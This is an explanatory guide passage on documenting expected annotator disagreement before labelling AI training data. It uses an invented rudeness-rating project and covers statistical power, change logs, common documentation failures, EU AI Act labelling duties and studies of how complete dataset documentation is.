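The last column is the hardest to fill in, because the project must be able to produce the result. Take the row about blunt corrections, and suppose that within each country, annotators' average ratings of these replies have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 60 people per country, the standard error of the difference between two countries is

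√(0.5²/60 + 0.5²/60) ≈ 0.09

The 95% interval therefore extends about 0.18 points on either side of the observed difference. If that difference is less than about 0.12 in either direction, the interval will fit between −0.3 and +0.3, and the team can conclude that it was wrong to expect a larger gap. With ten people per country, the interval would extend 0.44 points on either side and could never fit within that range, so no result could contradict the team's written expectation.

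The form has no separate section on ethics. Gebru and colleagues found that product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped together, so the researchers spread the questions across the stages where they arise. In this form, the team can consider privacy when it fills in the column on data to collect.

### Dates, changes and the final comparison

The team should date the first version and store it where nobody can change it unnoticed. Sending a copy to somebody outside the project is enough. Gebru and colleagues didn't intend datasheets to track versions, so the team also needs a log of changes.

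After the pilot, the team writes a second version of the record and logs what it changed, when and why. In the invented project, an entry might read: "Added a row on emojis. In the pilot, some annotators read a smiling face after a refusal as friendly and others as mocking. We will remove emojis from refusals." Expectations that the pilot contradicted stay in the first version, because deleting them would make the team's predictions look better than they were.

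Some rules will change even later, as they did when the ImageNet annotators kept asking about cases nobody had foreseen. For each change, the log should list the labels annotators gave under the old rule, so the team can decide whether to collect them again.

When labelling ends, the team compares what it expected with what happened. The results below are also invented:

| Expected difference | Result | Conclusion |
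|---|---|---|
| "Rude" may mean unhelpful | In the pilot, ratings of polite refusals had a standard deviation of 1.2 without the definition and 0.7 with it | Supported |
| Short replies may seem rude on their own | The pilot contained only two short replies | Not tested |
| "Kindly do the needful" may sound like an order | The phrase raised American ratings by 0.6 points and Indian ratings by 0.1 | Supported |
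| Blunt corrections may divide Nigerians and Americans | The averages differed by 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.23 | Wrong, at least for gaps above 0.3 points |
| Some people may be stricter than others | Two annotators differed by 1.1 points on average, and one annotator's two ratings by 0.4 | Supported |

An expectation that turns out to be wrong is worth publishing, since another team may be about to recruit people to study the same difference. The result needs careful interpretation, though, because annotators might have hidden a real difference if they believed the company wanted low ratings.

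The team will probably find patterns it didn't expect. Suppose it makes 20 further comparisons, such as between older and younger annotators' ratings of long replies, and there is no real difference in any of them. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Unexpected patterns therefore belong in a separate list, marked as found after labelling, until somebody tests them with new annotators.

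### How records go wrong

The most common failure is probably a generic answer. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) says that many dataset creators engage "only superficially" with documentation about annotators, and that datasheets have no scoring system to tell a good answer from a poor one. Checklists don't solve this by themselves. *TEDI* (2025), for example, asks whether a document mentions a given subject, such as a measure of diversity, and a vague sentence could satisfy many of its questions.

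"Annotators may disagree because of cultural differences" is too general to help, because it is true of nearly any project. A simple test is whether another team could copy the sentence into its own record unchanged. "We expect Americans to rate this phrase as ruder than Indians do" is probably specific enough, because it would fit almost no other project.

Gebru and colleagues argue against automating datasheets because creators are supposed to reflect on their decisions as they write, and may change their plans as a result. This is also a reason not to have a language model fill in the form. A model could still suggest differences that the team has missed, but the team has to decide what to do about them.

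Another failure is to list a difference and then do nothing about it. In the case study, the imaginary team shows each tweet without the surrounding conversation and expects that annotators will fill in the missing context themselves. But it neither supplies the context nor asks annotators what they assumed, so nobody can tell afterwards which disagreements came from the missing context. An empty cell in the form's design column would have made the omission obvious. If the team decides that a difference isn't worth addressing, it can write that in the cell.

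Explanations added afterwards are harder to spot because they often sound reasonable. The same imaginary team gets a kappa of 0.25 and concludes that poor data quality isn't the cause, since many demographic groups agree well among themselves and differ from the majority. But the team had not named those groups beforehand, and with enough ways to divide the annotators, some groups are likely to agree well by chance. In the real data from eight regions, unlike in this invented example, agreement within each region was very low.

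A record can also be too broad. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined XTREMESPEECH, a dataset that covers four countries and four languages, and praised its full data statement. But kappa for the Kenyan part is only 0.13, so a reader who judged the Kenyan labels by the description of the whole collection could easily trust them too much. A team working in several countries should state its expectations and make the final comparison separately for each country.

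### What EU law requires

Developers of some AI systems will have a legal duty to document their labelling. The EU's AI Act places detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. These requirements would probably cover rudeness ratings for a tool that scores job interviews, but not similar ratings for an ordinary chatbot.

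Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires suitable practices for managing this data. These practices must cover labelling and "the formulation of assumptions", particularly about what the data should measure and represent. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

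Under the article, the data must be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". This might worry a team that keeps conflicting labels, because the article doesn't mention disagreement. If the team recorded beforehand which conflicting labels were acceptable, the record would help it argue that those labels aren't errors.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation must contain, including labelling procedures and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind those choices. According to the Commission's *Article 11* page, developers must prepare this documentation before they put a system on the market and then keep it up to date.

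The legal deadline is therefore the product's release, not the start of labelling. A developer could comply by reconstructing its reasons years later, if anyone still remembered them. A dated record written before labelling would be easier to produce and more believable.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the dates, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. Until the others do, developers can't be sure how much detail about labelling will be enough.

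### Do such records improve datasets?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether writing an advance record, or filling in one of the older templates, affects the resulting dataset. A fair test would give similar teams the same labelling project, ask half of them to write an advance record, and compare the datasets. Completed CrowdWorkSheets for real datasets also seem to be rare.

The closest evidence is about the people who read documentation. McMillan-Major and colleagues cite research suggesting that datasheets can make developers more aware of ethical issues. But a developer who notices a problem in a finished dataset can't go back and ask the annotators a different question.

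We know little about whether the templates suit the people who have to complete them. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* notes this gap and reports on interviews in which 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered questions taken from datasheets. A group this small can show what people find confusing or tedious, but not how much answering the questions improves their data.

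There are better figures on how often documentation is missing. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, a study first published in 2023, looked at 100 popular datasets, 25 each from the websites Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UCI. They checked whether the page where people download each dataset contained various kinds of information:

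| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95% |
| How the creators sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| Uses that the creators advise against | 2% |
| How the creators manage older versions | 0% |

Information about the people who did the sampling, cleaning or labelling was available for 44% of the Hugging Face datasets, sometimes only as a tag, and for none of the other datasets. Some of the missing details may be in research papers, which Rondina and colleagues did not check. The figures are also a few years old, but they suggest that creators describe how to use a dataset far more often than how they made it.

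Links to papers or systems that used the data were available for 92% of the datasets on Hugging Face and all of those on UCI, but for none on Kaggle or OpenML. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the websites' design, because creators mostly supply the information that a site has a field for. A company could apply the same idea by adding the form to its labelling software, so that nobody can send items to annotators until the design column is complete.
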